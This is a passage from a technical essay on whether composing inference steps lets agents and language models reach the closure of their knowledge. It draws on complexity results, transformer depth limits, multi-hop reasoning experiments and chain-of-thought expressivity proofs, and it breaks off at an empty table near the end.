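Composing two functions that each run in time proportional to n², where n is the length of the input, can produce a function that takes longer than that. Suppose f writes out its input as many times as the input has symbols, so that "abc" becomes "abcabcabc". This turns n symbols into n², in time proportional to n². Applying f twice gives n⁴ symbols, which no program can write in time proportional to n². For an input of a thousand symbols, the first application produces a million symbols and the second produces a trillion.

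If the number of compositions grows with the input, composing polynomial-time functions can take more than polynomial time. Applying f n times to an input of length n gives n^(2^n) symbols, which is 10^1024 for an input of ten symbols. A long chain can also take exponential time when no result gets longer. For example, adding one to a counter with n binary digits takes at most about n operations, but going from all zeros to all ones takes 2^n − 1 such steps. With 100 digits, that is more than 10^30 steps.

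For an input of length n, the total computation stays manageable if the reasoner takes at most n steps and never produces an intermediate result longer than the input. If each step takes n² operations, the whole chain takes at most n³. A theorist who wants composition to be realistic, and not just possible in principle, has to assume something like these limits on the number of steps and the size of the results.

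Costs add under composition in Karpowicz's theory, so, as Karpowicz points out, the transformations within a given budget need not be closed under composition. Adding costs makes sense if cost is the number of inference rules applied. It does not work for running time, because when g is applied to the output of f, the running time of g depends on that output. The theory also allows cost to be measured by the length of the shortest program that computes the transformation. By that measure, the cost of "square thirty times" is scarcely higher than that of "square", though it takes far more work to compute.

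### When no program can decide what is in the closure

Even with unlimited time, a program that can reach every statement in a closure may be unable to tell that a statement is not in it. A set is listable if some program prints all its members and nothing else. It is decidable if some program can take any candidate and correctly determine, in finitely many operations, whether it is a member. The closure of a finite set of premises under finitely many computable steps is always listable, since a program can carry out the rounds, interleaving them if necessary, and print what it finds. But a statement that has not appeared after a million rounds might still appear in the next one.

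For some systems, the rounds end and this problem disappears. Datalog is a language of if-then rules for querying databases. Suppose a database records that Ann is a parent of Bob, Bob of Cara, and Cara of Dev. One rule makes every parent an ancestor of their child. Another makes x an ancestor of z if x is an ancestor of y and y is a parent of z. In round one, a program adds that Ann is an ancestor of Bob, Bob of Cara, and Cara of Dev. In round two, it adds that Ann is an ancestor of Cara, and Bob of Dev. In round three, it adds that Ann is an ancestor of Dev. Round four adds nothing, so the program has reached the fixed point. "Dev is an ancestor of Ann" isn't in it, so the program can answer that this does not follow.

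Datalog rules cannot introduce new people, so the set of possible conclusions is finite and the rounds must end. Four people form 16 ordered pairs, so there are at most 16 statements about ancestors. The same argument works for any finite database and any finite set of Datalog rules, although the number of possible statements may be large.

A program can decide some infinite closures as well as finite ones. For example, it can easily check whether a statement belongs to the closure of "1 is a number" under "if n is a number, so is n+1".

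First-order logic, which adds "every" and "some" to words such as "and", "not" and "if", is different because no program can decide, for all premises and all statements, whether the statement follows from the premises. A program can still list all the consequences of given premises, because proofs are finite and a program can check them. It goes through every string of symbols, shortest first, and picks out the correct proofs.

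The reason goes back to the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose a program D always determined correctly whether program number x stops when its input is x. We could then write a program N that runs D on x, loops forever if D answers that program x stops, and stops otherwise. Let j be N's own number. When N runs on input j, it stops exactly when D answers that it does not, so D is wrong about N.

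First-order premises can describe the run of a program. One premise gives the contents of the memory at the start, and others specify how the contents at each moment determine the contents at the next. With suitable premises, the statement "at some moment the program stops" follows from them if and only if the program stops. A program that could decide first-order consequence would therefore solve the halting problem.

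Negative answers cause the difficulty. If some program could also list everything that does not follow, we could decide whether a statement follows by running both lists side by side and waiting for it to appear on one of them. Emil Post showed in 1944 that a set is decidable exactly when both the set and its complement are listable. We can often prove that a particular statement does not follow, for instance by describing a situation in which the premises are true and the statement is false, but no single program succeeds in every case.

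An unlimited reasoner that uses first-order logic will thus eventually confirm every consequence, but it may search forever when given a statement that does not follow. This matters for theories that require negative answers. Xu (2026), in *Rate-Distortion Theory for Deductive Sources under Closure Fidelity*, describes a procedure for removing redundant statements from a knowledge base. It goes through the statements in a fixed order and deletes each one that follows from those that remain. Before keeping a statement, the procedure must establish that the statement does not follow. Xu therefore assumes a finite set of possible statements and a proof system in which derivability is decidable. Without such an assumption, the procedure could get stuck on the statements it should keep.

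A similar problem affects a safety check that Karpowicz proposes, which counts an answer as grounded if every claim in it belongs to the closure of some authorised evidence. If the evidence covers only Australia's population and largest cities, the answer "the capital is Canberra" is true but not grounded. Karpowicz proves that a program can carry out the check if the answer makes finitely many claims and membership in the closure is decidable. Both conditions are easy to meet when the evidence is a finite Datalog database. If the closure contained all first-order consequences of the evidence, the check could eventually approve every grounded answer but could not reject every ungrounded one, and rejecting those is the purpose of the check.

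### From functions to an agent

Premise (2) is a theorem, but premise (3) is a claim about what an agent can do, and no theorem about computable functions implies it.

For an ordinary computer, the claim is true if we set aside limits of time and memory. Someone who has F and G on the same machine can write a short instruction that sends the output of F to G. That instruction is the program H from the proof. H is so easy to write that (3) looks obvious, but (3) needs support because an agent can have F and G without having anything that does what H does. To compose the steps on its own, the agent has to keep the intermediate result until it is needed, pass it on in a form the next step can use, and then take that step.

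People often fail to use the output of one ability as the input to another. Some can enter a four-digit door code from finger memory but cannot say what the digits are. They can also add four digits, yet if someone asks them in conversation for the sum of the digits in the code, they are stuck. Miming the movement and watching where the finger goes may solve the problem, because it lets them read off the digits.

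The intermediate result may also fall outside the range the agent can handle. Someone who can square two-digit numbers mentally can get from 32 to 1,024, but may be unable to square 1,024. In mathematics, squaring is defined for all numbers, so this problem doesn't arise. In ordinary speech, "she can do g" means she succeeds on the sort of input people usually give her, and f may return something quite different.

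An agent can have everything it needs to draw a conclusion and still not draw it. For example, a woman may know how many fingers she has but never conclude that this number is not prime. When there are many facts and possible inference steps, the agent also has to find the ones worth combining.

A language model is one network that computes one function, from a text to a prediction of the next token. It does not contain separate programs F and G that a third program could connect. "The model can do f" summarises how it responds to certain prompts. Training may also have given the network a way to use the result of f as an input to g, but this has to be tested experimentally for each network. The network's design also limits how many steps it can combine in one pass.

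Karpowicz's worked example shows how a theory can take composition for granted. In it, a very small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, predicts the word after "The quick brown". Its single block of layers turns a grid of numbers X0, which represents the three words, into another grid, X1. From X1, the network gives "fox" a probability of 31.6%, more than any other word. In the theory, applying the emergence operator once produces the set {X0, X1}, and longer reasoning consists of applying the operator again. A second application would add the result of running the block on X1.

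The network never does this. After it makes its prediction, the surrounding program picks a word, and the next forward pass starts from a new grid that represents "The quick brown fox". The only new information this pass receives is the word "fox", so nothing else that the block computed gets back to the beginning of the network. The fixed point of the operator therefore contains states that this network does not reach. This makes the closure in the example a poor description of the network, but it does not refute the theory's general theorems, which concern whatever steps one puts into the operator.

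A developer can connect the two steps with a program that asks the model for f(x), then prompts it again to apply g to the answer. If the first answer is correct and usable, (3) holds for the model and the program together. It may still be false for the model alone, which is what matters when a user types in a single question.

Experimenters can test (3) for a particular model by asking, for example, who wrote *Middlemarch*, when George Eliot was born, and, in a separate conversation, when the author of *Middlemarch* was born. The second question has to use the name the model gives for the author, since a model may give the right birth year for "George Eliot" but not for "Mary Ann Evans". A correct answer to the combined question proves little if the model could have memorised it as a single fact, so the experimenters need pairs of facts unlikely to have appeared together in the training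 text. A model that reliably answers the single questions and fails the combined one is a counterexample to (3).

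## Combining steps inside a single pass of a language model

If a user asks only for the birth year of *Middlemarch*'s author, a language model has to begin its answer after a single forward pass, without writing George Eliot's name. Premise (3) implies that it can do this if it can separately identify the author and recall her birth year. The network's design limits how many steps fit into one pass, and some of these limits have been proved mathematically. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained model combines two particular facts.

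### A fixed number of layers

A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier positions into each position's vector. The feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately and seems to store most of the model's factual knowledge.

A layer works on all positions at the same time, and its results go only to the layers above. A computation that depends on the result of another therefore has to happen in a higher layer. Meta's Llama 3.1 models have 32 layers in a small version and 80 in the version with 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). A longer prompt gives each layer more to do, but the number of layers stays the same regardless of the prompt's length or the question's difficulty.

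Complexity theorists study this kind of computation with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes some true-or-false inputs and gives a true-or-false output. A threshold gate outputs "true" if enough of its inputs are true, for example at least three. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed depth for all input lengths and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length.

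Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such circuits can simulate a transformer's forward pass. Each transformer layer adds a fixed amount to the circuit's depth, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. The main assumption is that on a prompt of n tokens, each of the network's internal numbers has at most a constant times log n bits. That is enough to point to any position in the prompt, but too little to store a long prompt in a single vector. Real transformers use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, which is a stricter limit once the prompt is long enough. The theorem does not cover written-out reasoning, in which the model reads its own earlier output.

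The proof also gives a single program that uses very little memory and constructs the right circuit for each input length. The theorem would mean much less without it, because circuits chosen separately for each length could have the answers to undecidable questions built in.

### What the circuit bound leaves unproved

To conclude that a transformer cannot solve a problem, we also need to know that the problem lies outside TC0, and few such proofs exist. One example is deciding whether a statement belongs to the closure of a list of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C", meaning that it follows from the list by modus ponens. This is essentially Horn-clause satisfiability, which is among the hardest problems that programs can solve in polynomial time. If TC0 is smaller than P, the class of all polynomial-time problems, then no fixed transformer can decide in one pass, for lists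 of every length, which statements belong to the closure. Complexity theorists widely expect that TC0 is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou's *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for rules with a single premise each, such as P→Q and Q→R, by assuming another conjecture, L ≠ NL. This says, roughly, that a program with very little memory could solve more problems if it were allowed lucky guesses. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) considers how mastery spreads through deep hierarchies of prerequisite concepts, and leaves open whether TC0 circuits can track this spread in general.

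Even if all the conjectures are true, the limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and nobody knows how long. A transformer might still handle every list of rules that anybody would type.

### Why one attention layer cannot compose two long lists

Peng and colleagues also prove a limit without relying on a conjecture. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of n people, then the professions of n possible mothers (out of n possible professions), and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. Suppose also that three people split this prompt between them. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the question, which he has told to both of them. Grace and Faye may each send Xavier a message, but they cannot talk to each other.

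Grace can send the name of John's mother, Helen. Faye does not know which woman Grace will name, so her message must let Xavier look up any woman's profession. The full list has n entries of log₂ n bits each, or n log₂ n bits in total. If Faye sends fewer bits, there are more possible lists than possible messages, so two different lists must produce the same message. Those lists give different professions for at least one woman, and if Grace names her, Xavier cannot know which profession is right.

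In an attention layer, the position that has to produce the answer is in much the same situation as Xavier. The layer's H attention heads work in parallel, and each gives this position a weighted average of vectors from the prompt. For each head, the professions contribute d numbers to the numerator of this average and one to the denominator. At p bits per number, all the information from the list of professions fits into H(d+1)p bits. The weights can't single out Helen's entry, because the layer has not yet identified her as John's mother when it computes them. So if H(d+1)p is smaller than n log₂ n, the layer must get some questions wrong.

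For example, a layer with 4 heads, d = 16 and p = 8 can pass on 4 × 17 × 8 = 544 bits. A list of 64 professions takes 64 × 6 = 384 bits, so the theorem does not apply. A list of 128 takes 128 × 7 = 896 bits, 352 more than the layer can pass on. Peng and colleagues show that the probability of an error, over random lists and questions, is then at least 352 / (3 × 896), or about 13%. A layer of realistic size, with 32 heads, d = 128 and 16-bit numbers, can pass on 66,048 bits, so the theorem applies only when the list has a little over 5,300 people or more.

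The precision of the numbers matters, as *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) stresses, because a single number with enough digits could encode the whole list. The lists also have to be irregular, because if every mother on the list is a doctor, Faye needs to send hardly anything. Peng and colleagues remark that the list of mothers plays very little part in the proof, which works equally well for a single lookup if the name is not at the position where the answer has to appear. The difficulty comes from having to pass on a list before knowing which entry is needed.

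A second layer removes this difficulty, because the first can find Helen and the second can look up her profession. Peng and colleagues suspected that deeper networks have a similar weakness, but their proof does not cover such networks.

### What further layers add

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit for any fixed number of layers, again without relying on a conjecture. Their task is to apply L functions in sequence. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order, so the last one to be applied appears first. As in nearly all current language models, positions cannot attend to later ones, so the positions that hold this function receive no information about the others. For this task, the size of a network with L layers must grow as a power of the prompt's length, while a network with L+1 layers can be far smaller.

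The theorem applies to existing models only in principle. It requires H × d × p to be at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt. For the realistic layer above, H × d × p is 65,536, or 2^16. Even for a network of two such layers, the theorem would apply only if the prompt had at least 2^4096 tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits. So the theorem does not explain why any existing model gets a two-hop question wrong.

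Some chains can be followed in fewer layers than they have steps. Suppose a prompt lists each person's mother, and each person's position can look up the others. In one round, every position can find its person's maternal grandmother. In the next round, each can look up that grandmother's maternal grandmother, who is four generations back from the original person. After d rounds, the positions reach back 2^d generations.

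Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) used parallel work in this way to show, in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, that a transformer can decide whether a path connects two points in a network of any size if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the network's size. They calculate that 32 layers are enough for networks of up to 128 points and 80 layers for up to 2.1 billion, which is two extra layers for each doubling. No context window could hold a network of 2.1 billion points, so for this problem the 80 layers of a large model are as good as unlimited depth.

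These figures describe what a network could do with the right parameters, which training may not find. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this on a related problem, in which the network updates a state as each symbol arrives, and the depth at which training succeeded grew roughly as the theory predicts. But they trained those networks only for that task, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text, and many of the facts it has to combine are stored in its parameters rather than in the prompt.

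### Right answers without composition

Press and colleagues reported in 2022 that GPT-3 models often answered two factual questions correctly but failed on a question that combined them. They called this the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the test with newer models and more kinds of task. A prompt might contain ten book titles, each followed by its author's birth year, and then an eleventh title. Depending on the task, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters failed on between 20% and 100% of the combined questions for which it could do each step separately.

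On four of the tasks combined, the failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, which has 405 billion parameters but did no better than the 70-billion-parameter model. Some of the failures may be due to the format, because the model has to work out from the examples that the number after a book title is the author's year of birth.

Khandelwal and Pavlick then looked at cases where the model answered correctly. They decoded vectors from the middle of the network as if they came from the last layer, which shows what word each vector is closest to predicting. When the model had to give the Spanish word for an English word's opposite, the opposite appeared in English partway through the network. But the director's name never appeared when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director. The model may have learned a direct mapping from the film to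 the year, in which case these correct answers are no evidence for premise (3).

A model is especially likely to skip the intermediate step if the start and end of the chain appear together in its training text. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may do so, for example, when the question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year she was born. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions where this might have happened. In earlier experiments, from 2024, they had found that larger models were better at recalling the intermediate item but no better at using it for the second hop.

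### Facts that work in only one direction

A person who learns that Leonhard Romeis was the architect of the Palaeontological Museum in Munich can also name a building that Romeis designed. Language models often can't make this inference. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse. A model that has learned to produce B when given A may be unable to produce A when given B.

In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on 46 million facts from Wikidata, a public database. They then tested the models on facts that were missing from the training data but followed from it. The models could infer some of these, but had more trouble with reversed facts than with facts that combined two relations.

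A reversal involves only one fact, so failing at it is not a failure of composition. But such failures affect which steps a theorist may list before computing a closure. "From the building to its architect" and "from the architect to the building" have to count as separate steps, because a model may have one without the other. Each fact in a chain has to be available in the direction the chain uses it.

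### Composition after very long training

Wang and colleagues (2024) found that small transformers can learn to compose facts if training continues long after they have memorised their examples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used the same kind of set-up to find out when this works. They trained an eight-layer network from scratch on an invented world of entities and relations. The training data included every individual fact, but the researchers divided the facts into two groups and included two-hop examples only when both facts came from the first group.

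The network soon memorised these examples. Much later in training, it began to answer two-hop questions about new combinations of facts from the first group, and eventually got all of them right. Later still, it improved on questions that started with a fact from the second group and ended with one from the first. When the second hop used a fact from the second group, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued, although the network had fully learned each of these facts individually.

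Premise (3) therefore holds for some pairs of steps in this network and fails for others. The network can use a fact as a second step only if its training included another chain with that fact as the second step.

### Two facts from separate documents

We may learn little about commercial models from experiments on small networks, because commercial models learn from far more varied text. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) four such models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on invented facts. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question is then where Russ's spouse was born. Because the characters are fictional, no model could have seen the answer before.

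There were 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included the combined question and its answer, both with and without intermediate steps, so that the models could learn the task. For the other 243, it contained only the two separate facts, each in 30 different wordings. The models learned these facts and answered most of the combined questions about them correctly when they could write out the intermediate step. When they couldn't, all four models performed at chance. The two models for which the researchers could measure this gave the correct city no higher probability than a city from another question.

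When the two facts about Russ and Hay appeared together, either in the same training document or in the prompt, Llama 3 8B did answer some of the combined questions without writing out intermediate steps. But when the facts shared a training document, the model may have learned to associate Russ directly with Showing.

A better test of composition combined an invented fact with a real one. For instance, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. The model knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but answered only about 20% of the combined questions correctly. A reasoner that satisfied premise (3) would have scored close to 65%. Still, the model must have combined some of the facts internally, because 20% is far above chance and no shortcut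 could have produced it.

This makes it hard to predict whether a model will produce Q in a single pass when a developer deletes Q from the training text but leaves in P and P→Q. It will not if it behaves as it did with two invented facts, but it sometimes will if it behaves as it did with Scala. Balesni and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

### Why the second lookup fails

A popular explanation of these failures is the order of the layers. Suppose a model stores the fact about Russ's marriage in layer 20 and the fact about Hay's birthplace in layer 10. By the time the network has retrieved the name "Hay", the computation has already passed layer 10 and can't go back. When the model writes out its reasoning, "Hay" becomes part of the text, and the next forward pass starts again from the first layer.

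The order of the layers cannot be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and the models would get about half of the questions right. They also forced the right order on Llama 3 8B by training the first facts only into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts only into layers 12 to 24, but the model still performed close to chance. In another experiment, they rewarded the network during training for representing the intermediate person in the middle layers, and this did not help either.

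They suggest that the two lookups need different representations of Hay. In learning whom Russ married, the model learns to produce a vector that makes "Hay" the next word, but in learning where Hay was born, it learns to start from the vector for "Hay" in a prompt. Nothing in training makes these two vectors interchangeable, so the output of the first step may be useless as input to the second. The same obstacle arises in the proof that computable functions compose, where F might return a drawing while G expects a list of digits.

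Experiments by Zhang and colleagues support a combination of the two explanations. In their eight-layer network, the intermediate entity had formed by layer 5. When the network answered a question about a single fact, it had also found the answer by that layer, and the upper layers only converted it into a prediction. The upper layers had therefore not been trained to look up facts from the second group. The researchers then trained only those layers to do so, starting from internal vectors instead of words. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially, although the training included no new two-hop examples. Sending the vectors through the same layers twice also helped, because the lookup that had come too early in the first round could be done again in the second.

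It is less clear that large models work through a chain in the order of its hops. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, and recorded the earliest layer at which each item in the chain could be read off at the end of the question. For four-hop questions, the final answer was readable on average at about layer 4, and the first intermediate item only at about layer 19. An item may be present before this method can detect it, but these averages are hard to reconcile with a model that finds each item in order through its layers. Some evidence suggests that models use more of their layers for longer chains. Earlier studies found no such evidence, but *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) partly contradicted them after testing models on short stories about family relations with a controlled number of hops.

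### Frontier models on two, three and four hops

In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a test of the best models then available on facts they had learned in ordinary training. A typical two-hop question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium's atomic number is 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard. The element and the writer are unrelated, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the combination. The models had to answer immediately. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

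| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the single facts, so missing knowledge does not explain its score. It still did worse than the older Opus 4 on the combined questions. Users cannot switch off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so the test had to suppress it indirectly. The post estimates a little under a 10% chance that this greatly inflated Gemini's scores.

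The scores for Gemini and Opus 4 in the table come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers are irrelevant to the questions, but without them Gemini's score fell from 60% to 46% on two hops and from 34% to 18% on three. The extra tokens let the network compute at more positions in parallel, but they don't add layers. So a shortage of layers cannot explain why Gemini failed without the numbers on questions it got right with them.

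When the prompt repeated the question and tables of all the facts several times, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and over 75% of the four-hop ones. The model only had to match entries in the tables, without recalling anything.

Even this ability is hard for language models to acquire. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens of public text. The test prompt gave the birth years of three people and said which of them each of three other people shared a birth year with. It then asked when one of the second three was born. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. The best models scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

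### Closure or only a larger fixed depth

Language models have become better at combining facts in a single pass since the older failures. GPT-4 could barely answer two-hop questions, Gemini 3 Pro answers most of them, and newer models may well manage four or five hops. Anyone who relies on models being unable to combine two facts in a single pass should expect that assumption to fail.

Combining more hops is still different from closure. Premise (3) applies to composite steps as well as simple ones, so a model that manages three hops but fails at four is as much a counterexample as one that fails at two. Gemini's scores also don't fall as we would expect if each further hop carried the same risk of failure. It kept a little over half of its score from two hops to three, and at that rate it would have answered nearly 20% of the four-hop questions correctly, well above chance. The comparison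 is rough because the question types differ between levels, but the pattern looks more like a limit on the length of the chain.

A single pass could in theory combine a very large number of steps when the facts are in the prompt, because the network can combine many pairs of facts in parallel. This is harder with facts in the parameters, which the network has to retrieve before it can combine them. In the constructions of *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a model with N entities and R relations that answers k-hop questions in one pass needs either a very wide feed-forward part or vectors whose dimension grows as R^k × log N. With 16 relations, R^k is 256 for two hops and 65,536 for four.

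Repeated exposure has a similar drawback. Zhang and colleagues found that training on combined questions helps, and text that mentions both facts together also helps. But to the extent that the model learns the combination as a new fact, it has not inferred the conclusion, because training has added it to the model's starting knowledge. There are also far more long chains than any training text could contain.

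A network can get more depth by sending the vectors through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained a small network of this kind to follow paths of one to five hops, with one round for each hop. It then followed paths of eight hops without error, but at ten hops its accuracy fell to chance, even when it had enough rounds to finish. On another task, the same design's accuracy declined gradually and was still over 90% at depth 14 after training on depths of up to 8. Allowing more rounds removes the fixed limit on depth, but the network must also learn a step that still works after many repetitions, and it had not learned one for the path-following task.

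## Written-out reasoning and the proofs that it can compute anything computable

A model that writes out its reasoning runs through all its layers again for every token it writes. Over a thousand tokens, a network with 80 layers can run up to 80,000 layers in sequence, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of a chain. The top layer can pass a result to the bottom layer of the next pass only as a token, so the model has to write down its intermediate results. Writing them down also removes one possible cause of the failures on two-hop questions, since a name in the text has the form that the next lookup needs.

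Theorists describe the process with a function f that takes a text and returns the next token. If x is the prompt, the text after k written steps is f^k(x), where

f^0(x) = x
f^(k+1)(x) = f^k(x) followed by f(f^k(x))

For example, suppose the prompt describes a row of five cups, A to E, lists many instructions for rearranging them, and asks for their final order. If the first two instructions are "swap the first two cups" and "move the last cup to the front", the model can write BACDE and then EBACD. At each step it needs only the last arrangement it wrote and the next instruction. There are 120 possible arrangements, so each can have its own token. If complexity theorists are right that TC0 is smaller than the class NC1, no fixed transformer can solve this puzzle in a single pass for lists of every length.

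### What a given number of written steps can achieve

The cups are an example of a finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that for every such machine there is a transformer that simulates it by writing one token per input symbol, plus one for the answer.

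They extended the proof to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a fixed number of states and an unlimited tape of squares, each holding one symbol. At each step, its head reads the current square, writes a symbol there and moves one square left or right, and the machine may change state. The transformer in the proof writes one token per step, which records only the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. To read the current square, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, then finds the last token it wrote when the head was there.

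The number of written steps therefore matters much as running time does for an ordinary program. The table gives the results for yes-or-no questions of n tokens. The last row comes from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field. The other rows come from Merrill and Sabharwal, who took the first row from their earlier work.

| Written steps | What transformers can decide |
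|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems that a program can solve with very little memory |
| About n | Everything a Turing machine can decide in about n steps, but nothing that needs much more than n symbols of memory |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Every problem for which a program can confirm all the "yes" answers |

A logarithmic number of steps is only about 20 for a prompt of a million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no particular reasoning problem where that many would help.

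The row for P matters most for closure. A single pass probably cannot decide whether a statement belongs to the closure of a long list of facts and rules such as "if A and B, then C". With written steps, some transformer can decide this for lists of every length, and the number of steps it needs grows only as a power of the length. It could go through the rounds, writing down each new conclusion. For rules of this kind, the design of transformers does not prevent them from reaching the whole closure.

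As Merrill and Sabharwal point out, the theorem proves that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. Their construction also assumes an idealised network in which each attention head divides its attention equally among the positions it selects and ignores all others, and the precision of the numbers grows slowly with the length of the text. Although P is the usual standard for "practical to compute", running a large model for n³ passes on a long prompt would be impractical.

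*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar result with numbers of fixed precision, although the vectors must get longer as the prompt does. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC0. This class is even smaller than TC0 and excludes simple tasks such as deciding whether a list contains an odd number of ones. With T written steps, the transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. In the paper's experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on combining permutations (the puzzle with the cups), repeated squaring and working out a circuit's output, most of all for networks with few layers.

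These theorems treat a model as a device that answers yes or no, while a real language model assigns probabilities to texts. In *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) call comparing the two a category error and compare probabilities instead. A probabilistic Turing machine chooses some of its steps at random, so it prints each possible output with some probability. They prove that for every such machine, there is a transformer that gives each output the same probability once we delete the transformer's written reasoning.

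Deleting the reasoning matters because a model can reach the same answer in several ways. If it writes one derivation of "slippery" with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.2, the answer has probability at least 0.5. The proof requires numbers with no fixed limit on their precision, because a Turing machine may run forever.

### Problems that need many written steps

Proofs that a task needs many written steps mostly rely on an ordinary computer's ability to simulate a transformer. The network looks back at all the earlier tokens to produce each new one, so the total work grows roughly as the square of the text's length. A Turing machine can therefore simulate t written steps on a prompt of n tokens in about t² + n² steps, ignoring small factors. If a problem takes every Turing machine at least n⁶ steps, a transformer needs at least about n³ written steps to solve it.

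This argument also applies to Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition, where the running time of any decision procedure is at least doubly exponential in the length of the statement. The square root of a doubly exponential number is still doubly exponential, so writing out the reasoning does not make it feasible to infer everything in the theory's closure.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that a slightly larger budget of written steps always lets transformers solve more problems, provided the smaller budget is at least n. For example, transformers can solve some problems with about n^1.01 steps but not with about n.

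Their method is easiest to follow for n² and n steps. Suppose that transformers could solve every problem with n steps that they can solve with n². If a transformer can solve a problem with n⁴ steps, we can add stars to the end of each input until its length is n². Since n⁴ is the square of this new length, the supposition implies that some transformer can solve the padded problem with only n² steps. Another transformer could then start from the original input, write the stars itself, and solve the padded problem in about 2n² steps in total. Ignoring constant factors, the supposition then implies that n steps would be enough.

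Every problem solvable with n⁴ written steps would then be solvable with n steps. A Turing machine can simulate n written steps in time n², up to small factors. A theorem from 1965 shows that some problems are solvable in time n⁴ but not in time n², even with those factors included. Transformers can solve those problems with n⁴ written steps but not with n, so the supposition is false.

The theorem shows that such problems exist, but they may not be problems anyone wants to solve. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* mentions separate work that gives lower bounds for various natural algorithmic problems.

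### A real model that simulates a universal machine

In the proofs so far, the theorist chooses the network's parameters to suit the problem. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) instead prove a result about a version of Meta's Llama 4 that anyone can download.

The proof uses a Lag system, a very simple kind of computer that the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. Its whole memory is one string of symbols. In each round it reads the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds the rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. If every rule simply copied the first symbol to the end, the same symbols would keep cycling through the string in the same order.

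A Lag system can simulate any Turing machine, including a universal one, which can run any program given a description of it. The universal machine Lewandowski and colleagues chose has only 15 states and two tape symbols. The corresponding Lag system has 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. Fourteen of the rules produce two symbols, so that the string can grow, and the rest produce one.

To get the model to apply a rule, a program sends it a fixed system prompt containing all the rules, followed by the first two symbols of the string. The model replies with the output. Lewandowski and colleagues found a suitable prompt by automated trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback. They then tested all 1,857 rules at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token, and Llama 4 got every one right.

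This work builds on *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024), which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a slightly larger system of 2,027 rules. The group repeated the test on a later version of Gemini, but Google has since withdrawn that version, so outsiders can no longer check that result.

### One instruction, traced

One instruction of the universal machine applies when it is in state H and reads a 0. It writes 1, moves one square to the left and goes into state I. Suppose the tape contains 1 0 1 and the head is on the 0. In the rules of Schuurmans and colleagues, the string is

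1  0:H  1  #

where "0:H" is a single symbol that marks the position of the head and the state of the machine, and # marks the end of the tape. An arrow in the table below marks a head that is about to move left. Each row is one call to the model.

| Call | First two symbols | Output | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
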